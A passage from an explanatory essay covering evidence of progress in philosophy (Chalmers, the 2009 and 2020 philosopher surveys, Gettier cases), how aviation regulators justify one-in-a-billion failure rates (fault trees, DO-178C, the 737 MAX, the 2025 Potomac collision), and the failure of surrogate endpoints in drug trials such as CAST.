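It follows that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions as scientists have about theirs. The second premise could be false, even though it sounds like a truism, because "large" is a comparison with science. If scientists had mostly come to agree on falsehoods while philosophers slowly came to agree on truths, philosophers could have converged more on the truth than scientists despite agreeing less. Chalmers finds this implausible, so his argument depends mainly on the first premise.

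Chalmers supports that premise partly by comparing two lists of problems. Of the 23 that David Hilbert published for mathematicians in 1900, Chalmers counts about ten as clearly solved and seven as partly solved. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). But the comparison favors mathematics, because Hilbert chose problems he hoped mathematicians could solve, whereas Russell was writing an introduction to questions that philosophers had failed to settle for centuries. Maslen (2024), in *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?*, thinks we cannot yet say whether philosophy does worse.

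Chalmers partly explains the lack of agreement by saying that philosophers can usually reject a premise without giving up much else. Peter van Inwagen, for example, argued that if the distant past and the laws of nature together determine what you do, and you control neither, then you don't control what you do. Most philosophers who think you could still have free will in that case reply that you can sometimes control an effect without controlling its causes. Van Inwagen finds that reply hard to believe, but no experiment refutes it. Both sides learn from such arguments what else they have to accept, and they keep their positions.

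### Two surveys of philosophers

In November 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, to choose between answers to 30 questions. About 47 percent, or 931 people, replied. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) also reports that philosophers were poor at guessing their colleagues' views, which is a good reason to survey them.

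In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe a larger survey from 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. To measure change, they looked separately at 100 departments like those surveyed in 2009. In these departments, 648 of 2,407 philosophers (27 percent) took part in the 2020 survey.

| Question | Most popular answer | 2009 | 2020 |
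|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Is there a god? | No | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if prior causes determine our actions | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Which moral theory is right? | Deontology, which puts duties before consequences | 25.9% | 22.5% |

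Even if the respondents were a random sample, chance could move figures like these by four or five percentage points, so none of the changes in the table is clearly a change of opinion. Some changes on other questions were larger but hard to interpret. Bourget and Chalmers measure each answer's support relative to the average of the listed answers. By that measure, non-classical logic, which rejects some standard rules of inference, gained 6.7 points, one of the largest shifts they found. But the share of philosophers who chose it rose only from 15.4 to 17.0 percent. The share who chose classical logic fell by almost 12 points, mostly because more people gave neither answer.

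Shifts among people who answered both surveys were small, mostly under two points. Bourget and Chalmers think much of the change within departments came from younger philosophers who had not taken part in 2009.

Among those who replied, specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (the study of what exists and what we can know) were overrepresented by about half, and women were underrepresented. Correcting for field and gender moved few results by more than three points, but nobody knows how the 77 percent who did not reply would have answered.

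Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and Chalmers would have liked surveys from 1809 and 1909 as well. He guesses that, on the big questions of 1809, 10 to 20 percent more philosophers may have held true answers in 2009 than in 1809, but only if they were right to move toward atheism and a physical view of the mind. A philosopher who believes in God would see the same figures as evidence of decline. So even perfect historical surveys could show only that philosophers had come to agree, not that they were right.

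### Old problems and new ones

Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, claims that philosophy has made no progress at all. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. In physics and biology lectures, Aristotle faints from shock because almost everything he believed turned out to be wrong. In a metaphysics class, he understands the discussion at once and raises his hand to correct the professor.

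Dietrich expects someone to object that philosophers now know slavery is wrong. He replies that activists and political leaders changed people's minds and that philosophers followed. Philosophers still can't agree on why slavery is wrong, which he thinks is what they were supposed to explain.

The claim that philosophers only follow moral change is too strong, as Dietrich partly admits by making exceptions for John Locke on equal rights and John Stuart Mill on women's rights. Jeremy Bentham also argued for legal protection of animals in 1789, a generation before Britain's first law against cruelty to cattle. Aristotle would also have had trouble in a modern logic class, because his logic could not properly handle a sentence like "every number is smaller than some other number", which Gottlob Frege's logic of 1879 handles easily. Modern logic allowed philosophers to identify bad arguments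 that Aristotle could not have analyzed, though Dietrich regards it as a veneer on the old problems.

Stoljar (2017), in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, is more optimistic. He thinks the historical record shows progress once we are clear about what a philosophical problem is. On his view, philosophers have solved many past problems, but new problems took over the old names, so it looks as if nothing has happened. Number theory also has open questions, such as those about primes, and people don't take them as a sign that it has failed.

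The mind–body problem is one of his cases. As René Descartes posed it in the seventeenth century, it came from three claims that cannot all be true:

1. A human being is an entirely physical thing.
2. Physical things have only properties such as size, shape and motion, and affect each other only by contact.
3. Nothing of that kind could talk sensibly about whatever came up, as human beings do.

Descartes accepted the second and third claims, so he rejected the first and concluded that the mind is not physical. But the second claim is false. In 1687 Isaac Newton explained the orbits of the planets by a force that acts across empty space, and physicists have since added fields and charges that Descartes never imagined. Newton's work removed Descartes's reason for thinking that no physical thing could talk as people do, though it didn't explain how people talk.

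Philosophers today use the same name for a different problem. Many ask whether a creature could be physically identical to a human yet have no conscious experience. If so, consciousness seems to be something beyond the physical facts. That argument doesn't depend on contact or speech, so Newton's discovery doesn't affect it.

*Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously*, a reply to Stoljar, argues that some controversies about the mind are essentially the same as in the seventeenth century. Whether the problem has changed depends on how broadly we describe it. Philosophers have rejected Descartes's particular argument, which is enough to refute Dietrich's claim that there has been no progress at all. But they still don't agree on whether the mind is physical, so Chalmers's more modest conclusion stands.

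### What philosophers learned from Gettier

Chalmers thinks agreement on true answers is one kind of progress among several. Philosophers may also understand a question better, refute a position, draw a useful distinction or hand a question over to a new science.

Many philosophers once thought that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in three pages. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and without knowing it he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers say he doesn't know it.

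The response to Gettier has been disappointing as an attempt to find the true answer. Philosophers have proposed dozens of new definitions of knowledge without agreeing on one. In the 2020 survey, 32 percent of those who answered favored an analysis other than justified true belief, and 31 percent thought that knowledge has no analysis.

Gettier did much better at refuting a position. When Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, most suggestions were arguments against specific views, and he uses Gettier's as a standard example. But the agreement is weaker than its reputation. In the 2020 survey, 24 percent of respondents still accepted or leaned toward justified true belief. Some of them may use "justified" so strictly that Smith's belief doesn't qualify, but the survey had no question about this.

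Counterexamples also taught philosophers to distinguish between having good reasons, using a reliable method and being right by luck. An early proposal was that knowledge must not rest on any false belief, which would mean Smith lacked knowledge because he wrongly believed that Jones would get the job. Then Alvin Goldman described a driver who sees a real barn, unaware that the countryside is full of fake barn fronts. The driver relies on no false belief about what he sees, yet many people deny that he knows it is a barn.

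In 1994 Linda Zagzebski explained why philosophers kept finding counterexamples to definitions of knowledge. If a false belief can meet every condition of a definition except truth, a philosopher can build a counterexample by describing a case in which bad luck makes such a belief false, then adding a second stroke of luck that makes it true. The person now satisfies the whole definition but is right only by accident. Like the barrier results about P versus NP, her argument rules out a class of solutions without supplying one.

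Anyone who follows these arguments probably understands knowledge better than philosophers did in 1962. Finnur Dellsén, Insa Lawler and James Norton argue that philosophy progresses when it puts people in a position to understand more. On that view, two philosophers can both have gained from the debate and still disagree about the definition. But people can feel they understand something when they don't. Avigad's proposal for mathematics, that understanding is a set of abilities, would help here. A student who has grasped Zagzebski's argument should be able to construct a counterexample to a definition he has never seen.

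The remaining standard is whether a question has passed to a new science, as many have to physics, psychology, linguistics and economics. Very little of Gettier's question has passed to one, though psychologists can study who agrees that Smith lacks knowledge. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that American students of East Asian descent often disagreed, but later studies mostly failed to reproduce this result. Such experiments test how widely people share the judgment, but they don't test what knowledge is. Chalmers similarly notes that psychologists answered many earlier questions about the mind without settling how it is related to the body.

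### When agreement is evidence

Suppose 100 philosophers answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 55 percent of the time. If they split 60 to 40, the odds are about 55 to 1 that the majority is right, assuming both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. Now suppose they learned their views from five teachers, with 20 students each, and every student repeats the teacher's view. A 60 to 40 split then means only that three teachers disagreed with two, and the odds fall to about 1.2 to 1.

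Philosophers form their views only partly independently of one another. They read many of the same books and learn early which positions their teachers consider respectable. They can also share a bias without knowing it. The 2020 survey included two questions about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. One asked whether to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and the other asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. The share who would divert the trolley differed by about 12 percentage points depending on which question came first. The order of the questions has no bearing on what is right, so at least some of the agreement came from the way the survey presented the questions.

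Specialists are not a random group either, so giving their answers more weight may not solve the problem. The survey results leave out people who chose none of the listed answers.

| View | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| There is a god | 78% | 17% |
| Knowledge is justified true belief | 20% | 30% |
| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | 23% | 46% |
| Classical logic is correct | 54% | 73% |

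The specialists in the first row work on the philosophy of religion. They may have found good arguments that others have overlooked, or religious people may be more likely to choose the subject. The second explanation could account for the whole difference. Suppose 170 of 1,000 philosophy students believe in God and 830 do not. If 34 of the believers and 10 of the others go into the philosophy of religion, 77 percent of the specialists will be believers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

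Agreement within a field can also grow because doubters leave. A philosopher who decides that the questions of metaphysics have no deep answers has little reason to keep working on them. Those who stay will increasingly agree that their subject is worthwhile, even if nobody has found a new argument for it.

Newcomb's problem is less open to this objection. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and another box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Few students choose decision theory because they already care about this puzzle. The specialists' preference for taking both boxes is therefore more likely to come from studying the arguments, though it could still come from shared training.

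Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that their data cannot show whether specialists' views came before or after their training. A better study would record students' opinions before they specialize and again years later, including those of students who leave. If people who began on opposite sides came to agree after studying the same arguments, their agreement would be much better evidence of progress.

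*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that philosophers, like scientists, divide the big questions into small technical ones, which seems to make sense only if they rely on each other's results. Yet many think that nobody should settle a philosophical question by trusting an expert. If philosophers must check every argument themselves, they gain little from dividing the work, but if they accept each other's conclusions unchecked, their later agreement is weaker evidence of progress.

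### Judging by rigor

Timothy Williamson proposes a test that doesn't require agreement. In *Must Do Better* (2006), he argues that philosophers should hold themselves to standards that are easier to check than the answers to their questions. For example, they might make their arguments formally valid or compare their claims with findings from linguistics or another science. Rigor is then a proxy for getting closer to the truth.

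Williamson's main example is a dispute about meaning. Some philosophers, following Michael Dummett, wanted to explain the meaning of a sentence by what would justify someone in asserting it. Others explained it by the conditions under which the sentence would be true. Williamson complains that Dummett's side had decades but didn't work out its theory in detail for even a modest part of ordinary language. The other side produced detailed theories that linguists could test and extend. A reader can see this difference without first deciding what meaning is.

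Williamson also argues that small differences in care can decide whether a field eventually converges. If each step of a ten-step argument has an independent 95 percent chance of being sound, the whole argument has about a 60 percent chance. At 99 percent per step, the chance rises to about 90 percent, so later philosophers can build on the argument with far less risk. The Italian geometers produced unreliable theorems because they worked to the lower standard.

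However, rigor has not reliably led to agreement. Logicians are among the most rigorous philosophers, but in 2020 they were more divided over classical logic than other philosophers were. Philosophers who reward rigor may also neglect important questions that they don't yet know how to state precisely.

A more basic objection is that a valid argument can start from a false premise. Kurt Gödel left a formal proof that God exists. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used a computer to check Dana Scott's revised version and found every step valid. They later found, also by computer, that Gödel's original axioms contradicted each other, an error that readers had missed for decades. But these checks could not show that Scott's axioms are true. An atheist can deny, for example, the axiom that necessary existence is a "positive" property.

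## How does aviation show that failures are too rare to test for?

Like Gödel's proof, a reliability calculation for an airliner can be valid at every step and still go wrong because one assumption is false. Regulators rely on such calculations anyway because they want the worst failures to be too rare for any test to reveal.

US regulators rank failures by the harm they would do and set a maximum acceptable rate for each rank. The rates below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers. European regulators use the same rates.

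| Rank | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

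The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, cause a catastrophe. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies mainly to combinations of failures.

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Adding up the risk from every possible fault was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion flight hours. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982.

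The FAA says that these figures are not accident-rate goals. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit would probably not occur in that time, but 100 such conditions would cause about 30 catastrophes. The target is tolerable only if most of them are much rarer than the limit, or if there are far fewer than 100.

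### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*), which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*t*. After *t* failure-free hours, an engineer can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*t*.

To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. The world's airliners together fly fewer than 100 million hours a year, so even they would need more than 30 years, and the design could not change in the meantime.

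In 1993 two papers applied similar reasoning to software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate that it was as reliable as required. They also showed that a clean record is weak evidence by itself. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of running for another *s* hours without failing. For example, a system that has run for ten years without failing has only an even chance of doing so for another ten.

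Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could save time by measuring how a program improves as they fix it. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to under 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion range, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

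Another proposal was to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. This works well if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence for such rare failures. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that when they tested 27 versions of one program, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood later concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone could claim on scientific grounds was "relatively modest".

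### Fault trees and careful development

Since nobody can test a whole aircraft for long enough, engineers test its parts and calculate the rest. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a catastrophe, such as losing all control of the rudder, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If laboratory tests show that each of two hydraulic pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, engineers can multiply the two rates to calculate that both pumps will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

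The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose one in 1,000 pump failures has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as contaminated fluid. Both pumps then fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the allowed rate. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The crash killed more than 100 people.

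The FAA warns that parts assumed to fail independently may not do so in practice, and it asks manufacturers to look for shared causes. Manufacturers examine which parts are installed close together, what a burst tire or a bird could hit, and whether one design or maintenance error could affect every copy of a part. Hidden failures also matter, because a backup may already be broken when it is needed. The FAA generally wants the chance that a dangerous hidden failure is present to stay below one in 1,000, which manufacturers can achieve with automatic checks or frequent inspections.

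Software doesn't wear out, so engineers have no laboratory failure rate to put in the fault tree. Developers instead follow DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011. They must meet 26 objectives if a software failure would have only minor effects, and 71 if it could be catastrophic. For example, they have to trace the code to written requirements and have other people check much of the work. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If an alarm should sound when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is either low or slow, testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough to show this.

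A team that meets all 71 objectives has shown that it worked carefully, but it hasn't measured how often its software fails. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard gave no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because existing methods did not produce "results in which confidence can be placed".

### Where does the confidence come from?

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, agrees that airliners are extremely reliable but argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that tests and calculations could never have justified our confidence in them. Every test simplifies the world, and experts have to judge which simplifications are harmless. When the failure rate in question is one in a billion hours, even a small misjudgment can make the result useless. Downer calls accidents "rational accidents" when they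 happen because experts held a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. In 1988, for example, part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 in flight after many small cracks joined up in a way that engineers had not expected.

Downer argues that manufacturers change their designs slowly, so the service record of an old model is good evidence about a new one. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, and investigators study what goes wrong. Over decades, manufacturers have removed dangers that nobody predicted. He doubts this approach would work for technologies such as nuclear reactors, which have far fewer hours of operation and whose accidents do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

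The service record is good. The International Air Transport Association, an airline trade group, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If an average flight lasts a little over two hours, that is roughly one per 13 million flight hours from all causes, compared with the one severe accident per million hours that British regulators assumed in the 1960s. A single year is a small sample, and the count varies widely: 2023 had only one fatal accident. But the association also reported that accidents of all kinds fell from an average of one per 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 to one per 810,000 in 2020–2024.

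The Boeing 787's battery failures support Downer's claim about new designs. The 787 was one of the first airliners to use large lithium-ion batteries, and Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. Two batteries overheated in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such events by then would have been at most about one in 20,000.

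Many safety engineers agree with part of this. Lorenzo Strigini, who cowrote the 1993 paper, asked in a talk what regulators should do given that expensive analyses of such rare accidents are "so often wrong" (Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*). He did not attribute the errors to wickedness. The FAA says its numbers should supplement engineering judgment, and that a calculated one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows the failure can happen. It has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, which is similar to Downer's reasoning.

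Engineers still have good reasons to reject the stronger claim that calculation adds little. A fault tree can show that two backup systems share a power supply, even if the failure probability it gives is wrong by a factor of 100. Manufacturers also need some basis for judging a new model safe before its first passenger flight, when it has no service record.

Software may not need such a low failure rate, either. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Peter Bishop accepts that testing can't show that aircraft software is reliable enough, but points out that engineers correct faults once they appear and that most failures do not cause an accident. Suppose a program has ten dangerous faults, each failure has a 1 percent chance of causing a crash, and engineers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. The expected number of crashes over the whole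 life of the fleet is then at most 0.1, whatever the failure rate. This argument depends on people noticing every failure and fixing the fault before it causes another.

Evidence of careful development can also give experts confidence that a program contains no dangerous fault. If they are 90 percent sure of this, there is at least a 90 percent chance that the program will never fail dangerously, however long the fleet flies. Littlewood, Strigini and others have studied how to combine such beliefs with operating experience. The 90 percent is hard to justify, because that requires knowing how often similar programs turned out to have faults.

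Downer is therefore right that the calculations alone could not justify the confidence people have in airliners. But airliners have a service record only because engineers made the early aircraft safe enough to fly for millions of hours, and analysis helped them do it.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 has carried passengers since 1968. Boeing gave a newer version, the 737 MAX, larger engines that sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

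Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds, as they had trained to do for a similar fault. Under this assumption, the failure didn't count as catastrophic, so the rule against single failures didn't apply, and Boeing let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time. Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds without fully reassessing the danger. Its simulator tests also left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

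In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the model keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. That winter the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody changed the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

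The software did what its requirements specified, so even perfect compliance with DO-178C could not have prevented the crashes. Bishop's argument gave no assurance about the Ethiopian flight, because the fault had already appeared and nobody had fixed it. The crashes fit Downer's view that new features are dangerous, but they also show a weakness in relying on service records, which is that somebody has to judge whether the new design is similar enough to the old one. Boeing had a financial reason to say it was, since large differences would have required expensive pilot training.

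The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Manufacturers may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognize and the response doesn't overload the crew. The agency now asks manufacturers to have pilots and other specialists review this assumption, in a simulator if necessary. After the crashes, Congress also told the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of pilot response times.

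### Learning from accidents that almost happened

A precursor event is a near miss or minor failure that shares causes with a serious accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

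The United States started a national reporting system in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report a mistake or hazard to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the report. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licenses. The FAA also agreed not to penalize people who promptly report an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. These protections matter because the person who made a mistake is often the only one who knows about it, and most people will keep quiet if reporting it could end their career.

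Airlines also collect data that doesn't depend on people choosing to report. In flight-data monitoring, analysts search the recordings from ordinary flights for steep descents, hard landings and collision warnings. They can then calculate how often these happen, which is impossible with voluntary reports because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

When an accident does happen, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates it. The board has been fully independent of the regulators since 1975, which matters because the regulators' own decisions may have contributed to the accident. It can make recommendations but can't write rules or punish anyone, and US law bars people from using its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages.

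### The warnings before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner operated by PSA Airlines collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, which runs along the east bank of the Potomac River and has a ceiling of 200 feet. Airliners landing on Runway 33 crossed that route. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

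People had recorded many warnings in separate databases, some of which probably describe the same events.

| Source | Period | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data on 944,179 commercial flights | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
| The same data | The same period | 85 occasions when they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically |
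| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls between airplanes and helicopters |
| Automated risk reports | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 reports of potentially risky encounters around the airport |

Precursor events make it possible to estimate the risk of an accident that has not yet happened. Suppose two aircraft collide if they pass within 60 feet horizontally and 20 feet vertically, and that they are equally likely to pass anywhere within the 1,500-by-200-foot zone. The probability of a collision is then (60/1,500) × (20/200), or one in 250. At about 26 such encounters a year, there would be roughly one collision per decade. The real risk was probably lower because pilots who see each other steer apart, but the estimate is high enough to justify a closer look. The lack of any collision during those 39 months was much weaker evidence because, by the 3/*t*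 rule, it could not rule out a rate as high as one every 13 months.

Analysts could have done this calculation before the accident, but the FAA did not use its radar data to track close encounters there. FAA staff did review the 874 automated risk reports, mostly to check for rule violations, and classified none of them as near midair collisions.

A more familiar measure was misleading. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. These instructions occurred 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally, so the airport looked safer than average. But to limit false alarms, the system's designers had turned the instructions off below 900 feet during descent, which was where Route 4 crossed the approach. PSA tracked the instructions but had no access to the radar data, and it saw no unusual risk of hitting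 a helicopter.

Some controllers recognized the danger. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. Senior FAA managers did neither, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark dangerous "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for movements on the ground.

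Protection from punishment only partly worked. Controllers at the airport told the NTSB that they felt comfortable filing voluntary reports, but some other FAA staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired. The Army's database contained no near misses around the airport. The Army also did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety, so commanders could not see how often crews flew too high. Later, 13 months of radar data showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on that part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

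Even after the accident, investigators had trouble counting the close encounters. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) describes how early estimates conflicted with later ones and how the NTSB formed a special group to examine the data. There was no standard definition of when two aircraft are too close. The NTSB has asked the FAA to write one and to publish a database of close encounters, so that people outside the agency can also spot a dangerous route.

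## When can drug developers trust a substitute measure?

Drug developers care about outcomes that are common enough to count but slow to occur. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from trials in early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type driven by excess growth signals. It takes about 13 years for a fifth of the patients to die, but only about six for a fifth to die or have their cancer return. A trial that counts recurrences as well as deaths can finish in about half the time, but its result is useful only if treatments that prevent recurrences also prevent deaths.

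### From the laboratory to approval

Developers usually start by choosing a target, often a protein they think contributes to a disease. They screen thousands or millions of compounds for ones that affect the target, improve the best of them, and test those in cells and animals. A promising drug then goes through three phases of human trials before a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews it. The success rates below cover 2011–2020 and come from the trade group BIO, which published them in 2021.

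| Stage | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | What dose can people safely take? | 52% |
| Phase II | Does the drug seem to work in patients? | 29% |
| Phase III | Does it help patients more than a placebo or the usual treatment? | 58% |
| Review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

Multiplying these rates gives about an 8 percent chance that a drug entering phase I will be approved. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026) reports that the whole process typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion, and that about half of failures happen because the drug doesn't work and a quarter because of safety problems.

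Phase II has the lowest success rate because it is often the first real test of whether a drug works in people. Success in animals is a poor guide to success in people. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomized human trials. For stroke, it reports no evidence that animal results carry over to patients, despite massive investment.

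Developers use surrogate endpoints in both phase II and phase III, but a mistake does more harm in phase III. A company misled by tumor shrinkage in phase II wastes money on a larger trial, whereas patients may take a useless or harmful drug for years if the same measure misleads a regulator after phase III. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, therefore accept surrogates for early screening but want phase III trials, with rare exceptions, to measure what matters to patients.

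### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. According to Fleming and DeMets, people with these irregular rhythms, or arrhythmias, are almost four times as likely to die of heart problems. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The FDA approved three drugs that did this (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether the drugs helped people live longer.

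The US government's heart institute ran a pilot study of 500 patients, which was too small to show any effect on deaths, according to Veeva's copy of the trial record. It then started the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). The investigators were so confident that the drugs would not cause extra deaths that they originally planned a statistical test for benefit only.

CAST enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of the drugs to find one that suppressed the arrhythmia. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), they succeeded in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75 percent. The investigators then randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the main trial had already responded well, as measured by the surrogate.

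In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports the final totals, after an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the encainide comparison | 432 | 425 |
| Patients in the flecainide comparison | 323 | 318 |
| **All patients** | **755** | **743** |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
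| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| **All deaths** | **63** | **26** |

Patients on the two drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo, and 27 of the 37 extra deaths were from arrhythmia. The drugs suppressed the extra beats that doctors were measuring but apparently caused fatal arrhythmias, for reasons the investigators could not fully explain.

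Researchers kept testing moricizine in a second trial, but stopped that one early too, in August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with three of 660 who did not take it. For the longer term, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) lists 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

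Doctors may then have applied the warning too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) argues that guidelines extended it to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom CAST had not studied.

### Four ways a surrogate can fail

A surrogate works best when the disease harms patients only through the thing being measured, and the drug affects patients only by changing that thing. Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can fail.

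| | Causal paths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | drug → surrogate → outcome | The surrogate correctly shows that the drug helps |
| A | disease → surrogate; disease → outcome | Changing the surrogate does nothing for the patient |
| B | disease → surrogate → outcome; disease → another path → outcome | The drug blocks only the first path, so it helps less than expected |
| C | drug → another path → outcome | The drug helps, but the surrogate doesn't show it |
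| D | drug → surrogate → outcome; drug → side effect → outcome | The side effect can cancel or outweigh the benefit |

Yellow fingers are an everyday example of path A. They predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but bleaching someone's fingers won't prevent cancer.

Path C can lead developers to abandon a good drug. In chronic granulomatous disease, white blood cells cannot kill certain germs properly. Researchers expected the drug interferon gamma to restore this ability, but a trial published in 1991 found no measurable improvement in the chemical the cells use to kill germs. Yet only 14 of 63 patients on the drug had serious infections, compared with 30 of 65 on placebo. Developers who measured only the chemical would have missed this benefit.

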